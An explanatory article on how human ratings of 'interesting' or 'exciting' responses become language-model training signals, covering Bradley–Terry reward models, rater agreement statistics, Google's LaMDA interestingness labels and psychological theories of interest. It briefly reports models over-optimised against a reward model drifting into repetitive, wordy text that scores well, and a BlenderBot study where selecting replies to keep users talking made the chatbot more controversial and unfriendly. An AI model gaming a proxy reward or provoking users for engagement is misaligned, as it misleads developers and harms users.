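# Human ratings of what is interesting or exciting, and how their inconsistency affects language model training

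## How a rater's judgement becomes a training signal

Companies that build language models train them partly on people's judgements of the models' answers. A person reads an answer and records, for instance, that it is more helpful than another or that it is interesting. The developer gathers thousands of these judgements, trains a second model to predict them, and then adjusts the language model until the second model predicts favourable judgements of its answers. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the qualities developers ask about, such as accuracy, have a fairly firm meaning. "Interesting", "engaging" and "exciting" are looser, and people who judge them disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier judgements. How much that inconsistency matters depends on how the developer processes the judgements.

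A rater is a person who judges some quality, called the criterion. A judgement that a developer records and uses as training data is called a preference label.

### From prompt to label

A language model is first trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, stresses that this base model continues its input rather than answering it. Given a quiz question, it may well produce another, because quiz questions appear in lists in the training text. Developers therefore train the model further on example answers, after which it replies to what people ask. The model draws each token of its response at random from the probabilities it has computed, so one prompt can yield many different responses for raters to compare.

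A rater can give a rating, which is a judgement of one response on a scale or as yes or no, or a comparison, which is a choice of the better of two responses. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training on comparisons as common practice, with ratings often kept as supplementary data. One reason is that comparing responses is easier than writing one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey with the same main title, observe that tone and creativity are hard to capture in a single "correct" response, while most people can say which of two attempts they like more.

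Comparison labels often omit two things that matter a good deal for a criterion like interest: how strongly the rater preferred one response, and whether either response was interesting at all. Many labelling screens let raters grade the strength of a preference, on five points with a tie in the middle or on eight points with no tie, but Lambert notes that developers often reduce the answer to "A" or "B" before training on it. A slight preference for A then produces the same label as a strong one. The label is also relative, so if both responses are dull, one of them still goes into the data as the more interesting.

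### Fitting the reward model

Training produces far more responses than raters could read, so developers fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that estimates human judgement. They usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a score.

The labels are choices and the reward model's outputs are scores, so something has to connect them. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

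P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will choose A 50% of the time. If A scores one point more than B, the predicted share is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), which is about 1 / 1.37, or 73%. If A scores three points more, it is about 95%.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each label carries a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave it. When A scores one point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 for a label that favours A and 1.31 for a label that favours B. Labels for B push the two scores closer together, and labels for A push them apart. If 73 raters in 100 pick A, these pushes balance at a gap of about one point, and if 50 do, they balance at zero. Adding ten to every score would change no prediction,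 so, as Liu and colleagues explain, comparisons reveal only the differences between scores. A reward model fitted to comparisons of interest can therefore rank two stories without showing whether either one is interesting.

### Training on the scores

The language model then writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more probable. Because the reward model only approximates people's judgement, too much of this training makes the responses worse. Liu and colleagues describe language models drifting into repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated text that scores well but that people dislike.

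The common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original model. In an early application of the method at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained on

R = r − β log(π / ρ)

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the language model in training gives to the response, ρ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β sets how much drift costs. With β at 0.1, a response that training has made eight times as likely as before loses about 0.2 points.

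In one task, Ziegler and colleagues used a criterion close to interest. A model continued excerpts from books, and raters picked the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. After the model was trained on 5,000 of these choices, raters preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. A version trained on 20,000 choices did only slightly better, winning 53% of comparisons with the 5,000-choice version. A few thousand labels were enough to change the model's style substantially, even with a loosely defined criterion. It is harder to tell what the model learned to produce, because workers from the same labelling company supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts. The researchers warned that their results show a good fit to the raters' judgements, but don't show that those judgements captured what they cared about.

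Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It raises the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one. Its derivation still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, so it makes the same assumptions about raters.

### Human labels beside other signals in 2026

Human preference labels are now one training signal among several. A program can often check whether a mathematics answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls such verifiable rewards the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of signal by ranking responses first on checkable correctness and then on a score from the kind of model that developers generally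 train on human preferences.

No program can check whether a story is interesting, so the alternative to a human rater is a language model, which costs much less. In course slides, Lambert calls the evidence on this substitution mixed, because in academic studies AI-generated preference labels perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading companies treat their human labels as a competitive advantage. Outsiders do not know how much those companies use each kind of label for their latest models. Developers of an AI rater still need people's judgements of what is interesting to test it against.

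### What the procedure takes for granted

Three assumptions sit inside this pipeline, and loose criteria strain all of them.

A label can only record a preference if the rater has one. A rater who has no preference but is asked to choose will still click on something, and the resulting label looks like any other. Lambert shows a pair of ChatGPT responses he was once asked to choose between, which were so similar in content that any choice would have been mostly noise.

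The question then has to capture that preference. A rater may enjoy one response but pick the other when asked which is "better", or may judge by a quick visible sign. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters of summaries did the latter, treating copied sentences as evidence of accuracy.

Finally, pooling the labels has to recover a signal that the raters share. The Bradley–Terry formula has a score for each response but no term for the rater, so fitting it to everyone's labels at once treats all raters as if they shared one preference mechanism, as Liu and colleagues point out. Suppose one response includes a digression on medieval plumbing that half the raters find fascinating and the other half find tedious. The votes split evenly and the fitted score gap is zero, as it would be if no rater had a preference. A common refinement multiplies the score gap by a number for each rater,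 so that a rater with a value of 0.5 would choose response A 62% of the time where the plain formula gives 73%. This can account for careless raters but not for raters with opposite tastes, because anyone with a positive value still favours the response with the higher score.

### Measuring agreement

Whether raters share a signal is partly a matter of counting. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It flatters them, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. An agreement coefficient corrects for this:

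coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. In the OpenAI experiments, Ziegler and colleagues chose among four options for positive sentiment or summary quality, not for interest. They agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, so their corrected agreement was 0.47. On sentiment, they agreed with the hired raters 38% of the time, or 0.17 after correction.

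The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, the best known, estimates this from how often each rater gives each answer. For example, two imaginary raters might each mark 100 responses as interesting or not, once with a varied set and once with a mostly dull one.

| | Varied set | Mostly dull set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say interesting | 40 | 5 |
| Only rater 1 says interesting | 10 | 10 |
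| Only rater 2 says interesting | 10 | 10 |
| Neither says interesting | 40 | 75 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 74.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The two raters agree on 80% of responses in both the varied set and the dull set. On the varied set, each rater says "interesting" half the time, so by chance they would both say it on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of responses and both withhold it on another 25%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. On the dull set, each says "interesting" 15% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22.

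Medical statisticians see the same pattern with rare diseases and call it the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that it tends to appear when about 60% of answers fall on one side, and *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case where raw agreement is high but kappa is below zero. Both papers treat the low kappa as misleading, but that is less clear for labels of interest. When one of the imaginary raters called an item interesting, the other agreed 5 times in 15 on the dull set and 40 times in 50 on the varied set. On the dull set, they agreed mainly about what was dull. A developer who wants a model to be interesting needs raters to agree about what is interesting, and the low kappa is a better guide to that than the high raw agreement.

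Studies of raters also report three other coefficients, which Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, compare:

- Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, any type of scale and missing answers, which suits labelling projects where each rater sees only part of the data.
- Gwet's AC2 estimates chance in a way that reacts less when one answer dominates, and on an ordered scale it counts a near miss as partial agreement.
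- The intraclass correlation takes numerical ratings and gives the share of their variation that comes from real differences between the items, either for a single rater or for the average of several.

The choice of agreement coefficient can change how reliable the same labels appear. For yes-or-no answers, AC2 reduces to a simpler version, AC1, which gives 0.73 on the mostly dull set where kappa gives 0.22. Geijer and colleagues therefore warn against comparing kappa with AC1, and against comparing kappas from different studies except in broad terms. They advise reporting more than one coefficient. For a criterion that few responses meet, it is just as useful to report the share of responses that each rater marked as meeting it.

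A low agreement coefficient also doesn't show why raters disagree. Two raters with consistent but opposite tastes can score as badly as two who answer carelessly. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring within-rater consistency, which is how often a rater gives the same answer when shown the same item again.

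## A complete example: interestingness labels in Google's LaMDA

LaMDA, a family of conversational models that Google described in 2022, is a well-documented case of a developer asking raters about interest and training on their answers. *LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) gives the wording of the question, the rule for pooling the answers, and how Google used the result. The models are long out of date, and their training was simpler than the comparison-based method above. Google collected yes-or-no ratings, trained a classifier to predict them, and used no reinforcement learning. However, LaMDA's interestingness scores measure interest itself rather than general preference.

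### Why Google added the criterion

Google had judged LaMDA's predecessor, a chatbot called Meena, on two criteria. A response was sensible if it made sense in context, and specific if it would not fit equally well into many other conversations. The second criterion penalized vague replies, which can score well on the first. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) tested a program called GenericBot in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. It answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok", and scored 70% on sensibleness, while DialoGPT, a neural chatbot, scored 62%.

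As the models improved, their responses could be sensible and specific but still dull. Thoppilan and colleagues give the example of someone asking how to throw a ball. A model could reply that you pick it up and then throw it, which meets both criteria. They preferred an answer that described the grip, the swing of the arm and the release, and they called the missing quality interestingness. Google had already said in its May 2021 announcement, *LaMDA*, that it was exploring this quality.

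The ball example fits the eventual instructions only loosely, because the longer answer is more useful but few people would call it witty or unexpected. Thoppilan and colleagues also wanted to distinguish interestingness from a model's ability to draw the user into further conversation, which is closer to what "engaging" usually means.

### The question and the labels

Paid workers held 6,400 conversations of 14 to 30 turns each with LaMDA, on any topic they liked. Other workers then rated the model's responses. They saw a conversation between "A" and "B", were told to treat it as everything the two had ever said to each other, and judged B's latest response.

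The instructions told raters to choose "Interesting" if the response would "likely catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity", or if it was insightful, unexpected or witty. They were to choose "Not interesting" if it was monotonous and predictable, or if they were unsure. The instructions referred to "someone's" attention without saying whose, so a rater bored by tennis could still label a comment about tennis interesting. They also gave no example of an interesting response, although they illustrated specificity with two possible replies to a tennis fan.

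A survey of chatbot evaluation, *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), recommends rating interestingness only in evaluations that cover several turns, on the grounds that nobody can judge it from one response. LaMDA's raters saw the earlier conversation, which partly meets this objection, but they still judged each response separately and had not taken part in the conversation.

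Raters answered the three questions in order. If a rater did not mark a response as sensible, Google did not ask that rater about specificity or interest and recorded "no" for both. If the rater found it sensible but not specific, Google recorded "no" for interest. Five raters judged each response, and it counted as interesting if at least three said "yes".

Thoppilan and colleagues report the size of this dataset as 121,000 turns in the main text and 61,000 in a table, without explaining the difference. The larger figure gives an average of 19 turns per conversation, which is within the required range, but the smaller gives fewer than 10, which is too few. Adiwardana and colleagues counted turns on both sides of a conversation, so it is most likely that the 121,000 turns include the workers' own messages and that about 61,000 responses received labels.

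### What a vote of three in five settles

Suppose 60% of all possible raters would call a response interesting, and Google picks five of them at random. The chance of at least three "yes" votes is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The response therefore gets the label "interesting" 68% of the time. If two separate panels of five raters judged it, they would give it opposite labels with probability 2 × 0.683 × 0.317, or 43%.

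| Share of possible raters who would say "yes" | Panel of five says "yes" | Two single raters disagree | Two panels disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 32% | 11% |
| 40% | 32% | 48% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 48% | 43% |
| 80% | 94% | 32% | 11% |

Using five raters instead of one helps a good deal when opinion leans clearly one way. When 80% of people would say "yes", five raters cut disagreement between panels from 32% to 11%. When 60% would, five raters barely help, and Google would have needed roughly 60 per response to reach 11%. Even if every rater were careful and perfectly consistent, two panels would still differ because they contain different people.

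The vote also discards information, since a response with three "yes" votes gets the same label as one with five. If a fifth of people would find a response interesting, a classifier that learned the labels perfectly would give it a 6% chance of being interesting, because it predicts whether most of the panel would vote "yes" rather than the share of people who would.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) describes three to five labels per item, followed by a vote, as the conventional way to evaluate models. The paper simulated comparisons between two models, using patterns of disagreement from real labels of toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and job-related tweets. The smallest budgets that gave repeatable results almost always involved more than ten raters per item. But *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary of the work, adds that extra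 items help more than extra raters if the aim is only to check a model against the majority verdict. None of the data concerned how interesting a response was. Still, the distinction applies to LaMDA, where five raters can give a reasonably steady average over many responses even though the label on any one response is close to random.

### How often the raters agreed

The published results don't show how many responses divided opinion, so we can't tell how many of LaMDA's labels were near coin tosses. Thoppilan and colleagues report neither an agreement coefficient for interestingness nor a test of within-rater consistency, and they write that they "did not examine patterns of disagreement between crowdworkers".

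Earlier studies give reason to suspect that agreement was low. Adiwardana and colleagues reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity in their evaluation of Meena. They had considered more subjective questions but rejected them because agreement fell. *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), a chatbot study by See, Roller and colleagues that the LaMDA team cites, describes interestingness as particularly subjective and hard to calibrate across raters. An alpha below 0.30 for LaMDA's interestingness question would be unsurprising, but that is a guess.

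Google piloted the safety labelling task with ten people and had four experts label 100 conversations as a reference. But Thoppilan and colleagues describe no similar pilot for the quality questions, and say that the complexity of subjective judgements limited their efforts to refine the instructions or check raters against experts.

### What the defaults and gates do to the labels

For all three questions, raters were instructed to choose the negative answer when in doubt. Thoppilan and colleagues also mention a "maybe" option, but only "yes" votes counted, so "maybe" had the same effect as "no".

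The default gives unsure raters a common rule, which makes labels more stable for mediocre responses but less stable for fairly good ones. For example, 50% of raters might find a response interesting, 30% might find it dull and 20% might be unsure. If the unsure raters guessed, about 60% of all raters would say "yes", and a panel would label the response interesting 68% of the time. With the default, only 50% say "yes", and a panel is equally likely to label it either way. For a weaker response, with 30% interested and 20% unsure, the default lowers the "yes" share from 40% to 30%, and the chance that two panels disagree falls from 43% to 27%.

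Raters who judge a response not sensible or not specific are counted as saying "no" on interest without being asked, which also makes the "interesting" label less likely. Suppose 80% of raters consider a response sensible and specific, and 75% of those find it interesting. Only 60% of all raters then count as a "yes" for interest. Since the label requires a "yes" from at least three of five raters, the response gets it 68% of the time, compared with 90% if every rater had answered the question and 75% had said "yes". Some of the apparent disagreement about interest would be disagreement about whether the response was sensible and specific.

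Without the gates, a model might earn credit for surprising nonsense. But the instructions told raters to fail a response on sensibleness if anything seemed "off", including factual errors, so raters could reject a deliberately absurd joke before judging whether it was witty. In the training data, a zero for interestingness can mean that raters found the response nonsensical, generic or dull, or that they weren't sure.

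### From labels to responses

Google trained LaMDA to predict the ratings. Each training example contained a conversation, a response, the name of a criterion and a 0 or 1, and the model learned to predict only that last digit. The same network could then write a response and estimate the probability that raters would call it interesting.

In use, LaMDA wrote several candidate responses, discarded those with low predicted safety, and sent the user the one with the highest value of

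3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Thoppilan and colleagues chose the triple weight on sensibleness because it worked well across their metrics. With this weight, a difference in sensibleness can fairly easily outweigh a larger difference in interestingness. Suppose two candidates each have a 75% chance of being specific. One has a 95% chance of being sensible and a 10% chance of being interesting, and scores 3.70. The other has a 78% chance of being sensible and a 60% chance of being interesting, but scores slightly lower, at 3.69. The rating procedure adds to this effect, because a response that raters found senseless also received a "no" on the other two criteria.

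The labels affected what LaMDA wrote as well as how it chose between candidate responses. Google used the classifiers to score 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the original training text, kept 800,000 that they rated as safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and trained LaMDA further on those. Google did this to increase the proportion of high-quality candidates, according to Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) in *LaMDA*, a Google blog post. A classifier trained on roughly 61,000 rated responses helped select a dataset thirteen times as large, so any quirk in the raters' idea of what is interesting could also affect the larger dataset.

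### How interesting the trained model was

Google tested each model on 1,477 conversations from the Meena project, with five raters per response and the same three-vote rule. The table shows the percentage of responses that met each criterion for models of three sizes, measured in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
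| Before tuning, 2 billion | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 |
| Before tuning, 8 billion | 79.1 | 46.5 | 11.3 |
| Before tuning, 137 billion | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 |
| LaMDA, 2 billion | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 |
| LaMDA, 8 billion | 88.0 | 77.4 | 22.2 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 |

Tuning affected interestingness scores more than model size did. The smallest tuned model scored almost eight points higher than the largest untuned one. With 1,477 responses, each score has a margin of error of about ±2 points, so the gains from tuning are much larger than chance would likely produce. The differences between the three tuned models are harder to interpret.

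It is less clear that the largest model became more interesting apart from becoming more specific. If the test used the same gates as the training labels, only specific responses could count as interesting. Before tuning, 49.8% of responses were specific and 15.8% were interesting, so 32% of the specific responses were interesting. After tuning, 79.0% were specific and 25.7% were interesting, which raises that share only to 33%. Nearly all of the ten-point gain in interestingness is what one would expect if LaMDA had become more specific and its specific responses were no more interesting than before. In the smallest model, the share of specific responses that were interesting rose from 23% to 31%, so tuning may have done more to make that model's responses interesting.

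The tuned LaMDA models also scored higher on interestingness than people did. Google paid workers to write responses to a sample of the test conversations and explicitly told them to be interesting as well as sensible and specific. Thoppilan and colleagues warn that this may be a weak baseline, because the workers had little training and no incentive to write well, and very interesting responses are hard to produce for limited pay. The result therefore doesn't show that LaMDA is more interesting than people who are good at conversation. Google had also selected LaMDA's responses using predictions of the same kind of ratings used in the test.

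Other researchers later used the criterion to evaluate chatbots. In *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (2024), raters judged on a five-point scale whether a response was likely to engage or appeal to the conversation partner. Interestingness again scored lower than sensibleness (roughly 0.70 to 0.74 against about 0.85), but the gap was far smaller than LaMDA's. The models and conversations also differed, so the smaller gap can't be attributed entirely to the scale and wording.

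In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), the people who talked to the chatbots also rated them, using questions modelled on LaMDA's. They rated TextDavinci, an OpenAI model, as the most interesting, but were about as inclined to keep talking to Davinci, an older model whose responses were the most specific to what they had said.

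## What "interesting" and "exciting" ask a rater to judge

LaMDA's raters could call a response interesting because it was witty, unexpected or insightful, or because it would catch someone's attention. Two raters could therefore give the same rating for unrelated reasons, or opposite ratings without disagreeing about anything in the response.

"Interesting" is ambiguous because it covers several qualities, such as novelty, surprise, wit and usefulness, and a response can have one without the rest. It is relative because what counts as interesting depends on who is judging and what they already know. It is also vague because there is no fixed point at which "mildly interesting" becomes "interesting". Researchers often conflate these three problems. For example, *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (Abdullahu and Grabner, 2025), a study of photographs, calls interestingness "inherently ambiguous"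 and then explains that it varies with the observer, which is relativity. The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem leaves the others in place.

### One answer, two readers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the night sky is dark. It replies that the universe is not infinitely old, and that if stars had always existed and filled endless space evenly, there would be a star in every direction and the whole sky would shine. Two people rate the answer. One has never studied astronomy and had assumed the sky is dark because the sun has set. The other is an astronomer who teaches this argument, known as Olbers' paradox.

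If the question is only "Is this interesting?", the novice might say "yes" because the reply is surprising, and the astronomer might say "yes" because it fits a good argument into one sentence. Either might say "no" because the reply isn't funny or has no practical use. A developer can reduce this ambiguity by asking about a single quality, as in "Is this unexpected?"

Both raters now understand the question the same way, but the novice says "yes", the astronomer says "no", and both are right because the answer depends on the reader. The developer therefore has to name a reader in the question, as in "Would this be unexpected to an adult who has never studied astronomy?" The astronomer may judge that better than the novice, having watched hundreds of students hear the argument for the first time.

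Two raters can both put a reply at six on a ten-point scale of unexpectedness and still give different yes-or-no answers, because one sets the cutoff for "yes" at five and the other at seven. This disagreement comes from the vagueness of the question. Asking which of two replies is more unexpected removes the need for a cutoff.

The three problems should also affect the labels differently. If the problem is ambiguity, raters should agree more when they judge wit, surprise and usefulness separately. If it is relativity, groups of raters should differ from each other, and still differ when they see the same items again. If it is vagueness, raters should put responses in much the same order but disagree about which of the middling ones deserve a "yes".

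Real data rarely show clearly whether raters understand a word like "interesting" differently or have different tastes. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad about what makes a mathematics problem interesting. The competitors rated the importance of several features, such as a simple and elegant statement. For each feature, their answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". Their answers varied this widely even though they had unusually similar training, and either explanation could account for the variation.

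### Novelty, understanding and gaps in knowledge

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who began writing about interest as a state of mind in the 1940s, looked for its causes in properties such as novelty and complexity. In an experiment he published in 1963, people rated complex visual patterns as more interesting than simple ones, but less pleasing. They also looked at the complex patterns for longer, but after several seconds with one of each, they tended to choose the simple one for another look. A developer who collected labels on those patterns would get nearly opposite rankings by asking "Which is more interesting?" and "Which is more pleasing?", and asking "Which is better?" could produce either ranking.

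Berlyne later proposed that pleasure rises with complexity up to a point and then falls, forming an inverted U. Marin, Lampatz and colleagues write in *Berlyne Revisited* that converging evidence for this curve is still missing. They suspect that results conflict partly because complexity has several dimensions and researchers define pleasure in different ways. Even if the curve holds for pleasure, it doesn't show that interest also falls once something becomes complex enough.

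Paul Silvia's account explains why interest can fall. In his view, emotions come from people's evaluations of events, called appraisals, and interest requires two. In *Knowledge Emotions*, a chapter in the online psychology textbook Noba, he writes that a person must appraise something as new or complex and also feel able to understand it. Something new that seems impossible to understand causes confusion instead. Surprise requires only that the event is unexpected.

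The chapter describes a study in which film experts and ordinary viewers watched clips from films submitted to a local festival. The experts found the clips much more interesting and much less confusing, and a similar study of experimental visual art had the same result. This fits the theory, but experts presumably chose their field because they already liked such things. Another of Silvia's experiments gives better evidence that understanding itself matters. People read two poems, and half the readers received a clue to the meaning of the second. Those who received the clue found the second poem more interesting and less confusing than the first.

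Curiosity is close to interest but is directed at something more specific. Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, described it as a kind of deprivation that arises when people perceive a gap in their knowledge. *The demand for and avoidance of information* calls these gaps specific unanswered questions that capture attention. It also notes that people want to know countless things that have no practical use to them, which is one reason to keep usefulness separate from interest. *IntrEx* (Tan, Parvatham and colleagues, 2025), which collected ratings of interest in English lessons, points out that on this theory a very simple text leaves hardly any gap, while a very complex one leaves a gap that the reader can't hope to close.

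Loewenstein also observed that curiosity is intense but short-lived, and that satisfying it tends to disappoint. A rating may therefore depend on when the rater makes it. For example, a response that ends by promising an astonishing fact could score well if it is rated at that point, but poorly if the rater reads the fact first.

These theories predict disagreement even among careful, well-informed raters. Knowing more about a subject should increase interest by making it easier to follow, but should also reduce interest by leaving less that is new. Suppose the chatbot writes a second answer about the dark sky, comparing a spacecraft's measurement of faint background light with the total light astronomers expect from known galaxies. The novice can't follow it and prefers the first answer, about the age of the universe. The astronomer can follow it, hasn't seen the measurement before, and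 prefers it to the first answer, whose argument she teaches every year. They rank the two answers in opposite order, though each has correctly judged which one interests her more.

Training the novice further would not necessarily bring the two raters closer together, because the novice would tire of the simple answer before being able to follow the technical one. Hiring only astronomers would not remove the disagreement either, since one may have worked on the measurement in question while another studies planets. People with the same knowledge can also differ in temperament. The Noba chapter describes curiosity as a stable trait, with some people drawn to odd and unfamiliar things and others preferring what they know.

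### Difficulty, enjoyment and excitement

If interest requires both novelty and understanding, a rater who judges only novelty isn't judging interest. For example, a page of random letters is new to every reader, but almost nobody finds it interesting.

Difficulty is a more tempting substitute for interest, particularly with intellectual material. Mishra and colleagues asked 63 crowd workers with college mathematics experience to rate ten competition-style problems each for interest and difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 100. The workers had to think about each problem for at least a minute before answering. On average, a worker's difficulty ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in their interest ratings. This figure had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points across workers, though some of that variation must be chance because each worker rated only ten problems. For the reasoning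 models in the study, which date from 2025 or earlier, the figure was 90% or more. If a developer used one of those models to pick out interesting problems, it would largely pick out hard ones.

People can also find something interesting without enjoying it. When psychologists showed people calming and disturbing paintings, ratings of interest and pleasantness were unrelated, and viewers found the disturbing paintings highly interesting. A rater may likewise hesitate over an account of a shipwreck because it is absorbing but unpleasant.

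None of these experiments measured excitement, and their results may not apply to it. In everyday use, excitement is more physical than interest and usually looks forward to something good. A doctor may find a rare disease interesting without being excited by it, and a football fan may find a final exciting without caring about the tactics. A scientist who calls an untested research idea exciting normally also means that it might work and would matter if it did. Reviewers who score ideas for excitement are therefore partly predicting the results of experiments nobody has run. Two reviewers can be equally curious about an idea and give it different scores because one doubts that it will work.

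### Engagement as behaviour

Engagement often means behaviour that a developer can observe without asking anybody, such as whether a user keeps talking. This avoids having to word a question, but people continue conversations for many reasons. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested what happens when a chatbot's replies are chosen for their effect on users' behaviour.

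The researchers used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta, and a similar number from its users. They labeled each bot message 1 or 0 according to what the user did next. Under one rule, a message counted as good if the user replied at all. Under others, the reply had to be long, or long enough and also positive or joyful. They trained a classifier to predict each kind of label. The existing chatbot, which they did not retrain, then produced 20 candidate replies at a time, and the classifier picked the one with the highest score.

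Five crowd workers voted on each pair of replies, one selected and one from the ordinary chatbot. They judged which reply was better overall, not which was more interesting. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, then checked the replies for particular kinds of behaviour. Its answers matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

| What the classifier predicted about the user's next message | Wins minus losses | Asks for information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
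|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier (ordinary chatbot) | n/a | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 56.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 60.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

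Choosing replies to keep the user talking made the chatbot more controversial and unfriendly, and workers did not judge it to be better. Pang and colleagues suggest that it may have provoked people into answering. The chosen replies also asked for information more often, which is a gentler way to get a response. Choosing replies to draw joyful answers from the user halved the share of controversial replies, and the chatbot won 9.5 percentage points more of its comparisons than it lost.

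The evidence that engagement makes a chatbot hostile is weaker than the evidence that joy makes it milder. The percentages appear to rest on about 200 replies per method. If so, unfriendly replies rose from 18 to 25 with engagement, which could easily be chance, and controversial ones rose from 34 to 49, which is borderline. With joy, controversial replies fell from 34 to 17, which is harder to dismiss as chance. Selecting for answers of 20 words or more didn't increase controversy at all, and it produced the most preferred replies in the study. The researchers point out that fewer controversial replies are not always an improvement, because a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects.

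Engagement would be a poor measure of interest even if it were measured well. A furious user and a fascinated one can both write 40 words, and a user fully satisfied by an answer may write nothing.

### Interesting to whom?

Asking people directly brings back the problem of relativity, and developers have worded their questions differently to handle it. In the photograph study, Abdullahu and Grabner asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, "Is this image interesting to you?" and told them there were no right or wrong answers. Five people judged each of 1,000 images from Flickr, answering "yes" or "no" with a short explanation. At least four of the five agreed on 91.9% of the images, almost always on "yes".

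That figure shows less agreement about photographs than it seems to. Imagine raters who ignore the image and say "yes" nine times in ten. The chance that at least four of five say "yes" is

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.590 + 0.328 = 0.919

Such raters would also reach a consensus on 91.9% of images, nearly always "yes", so we can't tell from the result whether the workers were responding to the pictures. Abdullahu and Grabner concluded that people who are asked whether something is interesting look for something interesting in it, and they called the single-image results meaningless.

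They then showed workers 2,500 random pairs of the same images and asked, "Which image is more interesting to you?" This time, at least four of five workers agreed on only 56.3% of pairs. Coin flips would produce that much agreement on 37.5% of pairs, so the workers did share some preferences. The result is roughly what we would expect if 70% of people favoured the same image in every pair, in which case two people picked at random would agree 58% of the time. The question measures interest itself, although in photographs rather than text.

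Taste explains some of the disagreement, since the workers' reasons included "Love Ferraris!" and "I like birds". Carelessness may explain some too, since workers were paid one cent per judgement and many explanations were a single word. No worker saw the same item twice, so the study has no measure of each worker's consistency, which could separate taste from carelessness.

Raters asked whether a response is "interesting to you" are reporting their own reaction, and they can be wrong only by misreading it. LaMDA's phrase "someone's attention" requires the rater to predict how other people would react. A developer could test that prediction by showing the response to a large sample of people and counting how many found it interesting.

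Asking raters whether they find a response interesting can produce different labels from asking whether most people would, even if nobody's taste changes. Suppose 60% of people find a response interesting. Raters who report their own reactions split 60 to 40. If they are asked instead whether most people would find it interesting, and every rater judges the public correctly, they all say "yes", and the labels no longer show that 40% of people didn't find it interesting. Raters can also agree on a wrong answer if they share a mistaken idea of what other people like.

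LaMDA's wording is looser than "most people" because it leaves raters to decide which people count and how likely the reaction must be. Some raters probably report their own reaction instead of predicting other people's, and the data doesn't show when this happens.

The photograph study contains a similar slip. Its workers saw the words "to you", but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was prompted to judge only whether an image was interesting or which of two was more interesting. The model wrote that one picture of a man relaxing in a cluttered garage "might not appeal to everyone". This describes other viewers' interest, whereas the workers had described their own. The two kinds of answer measure different things, even though they can match on popular subjects such as birds and flowers.

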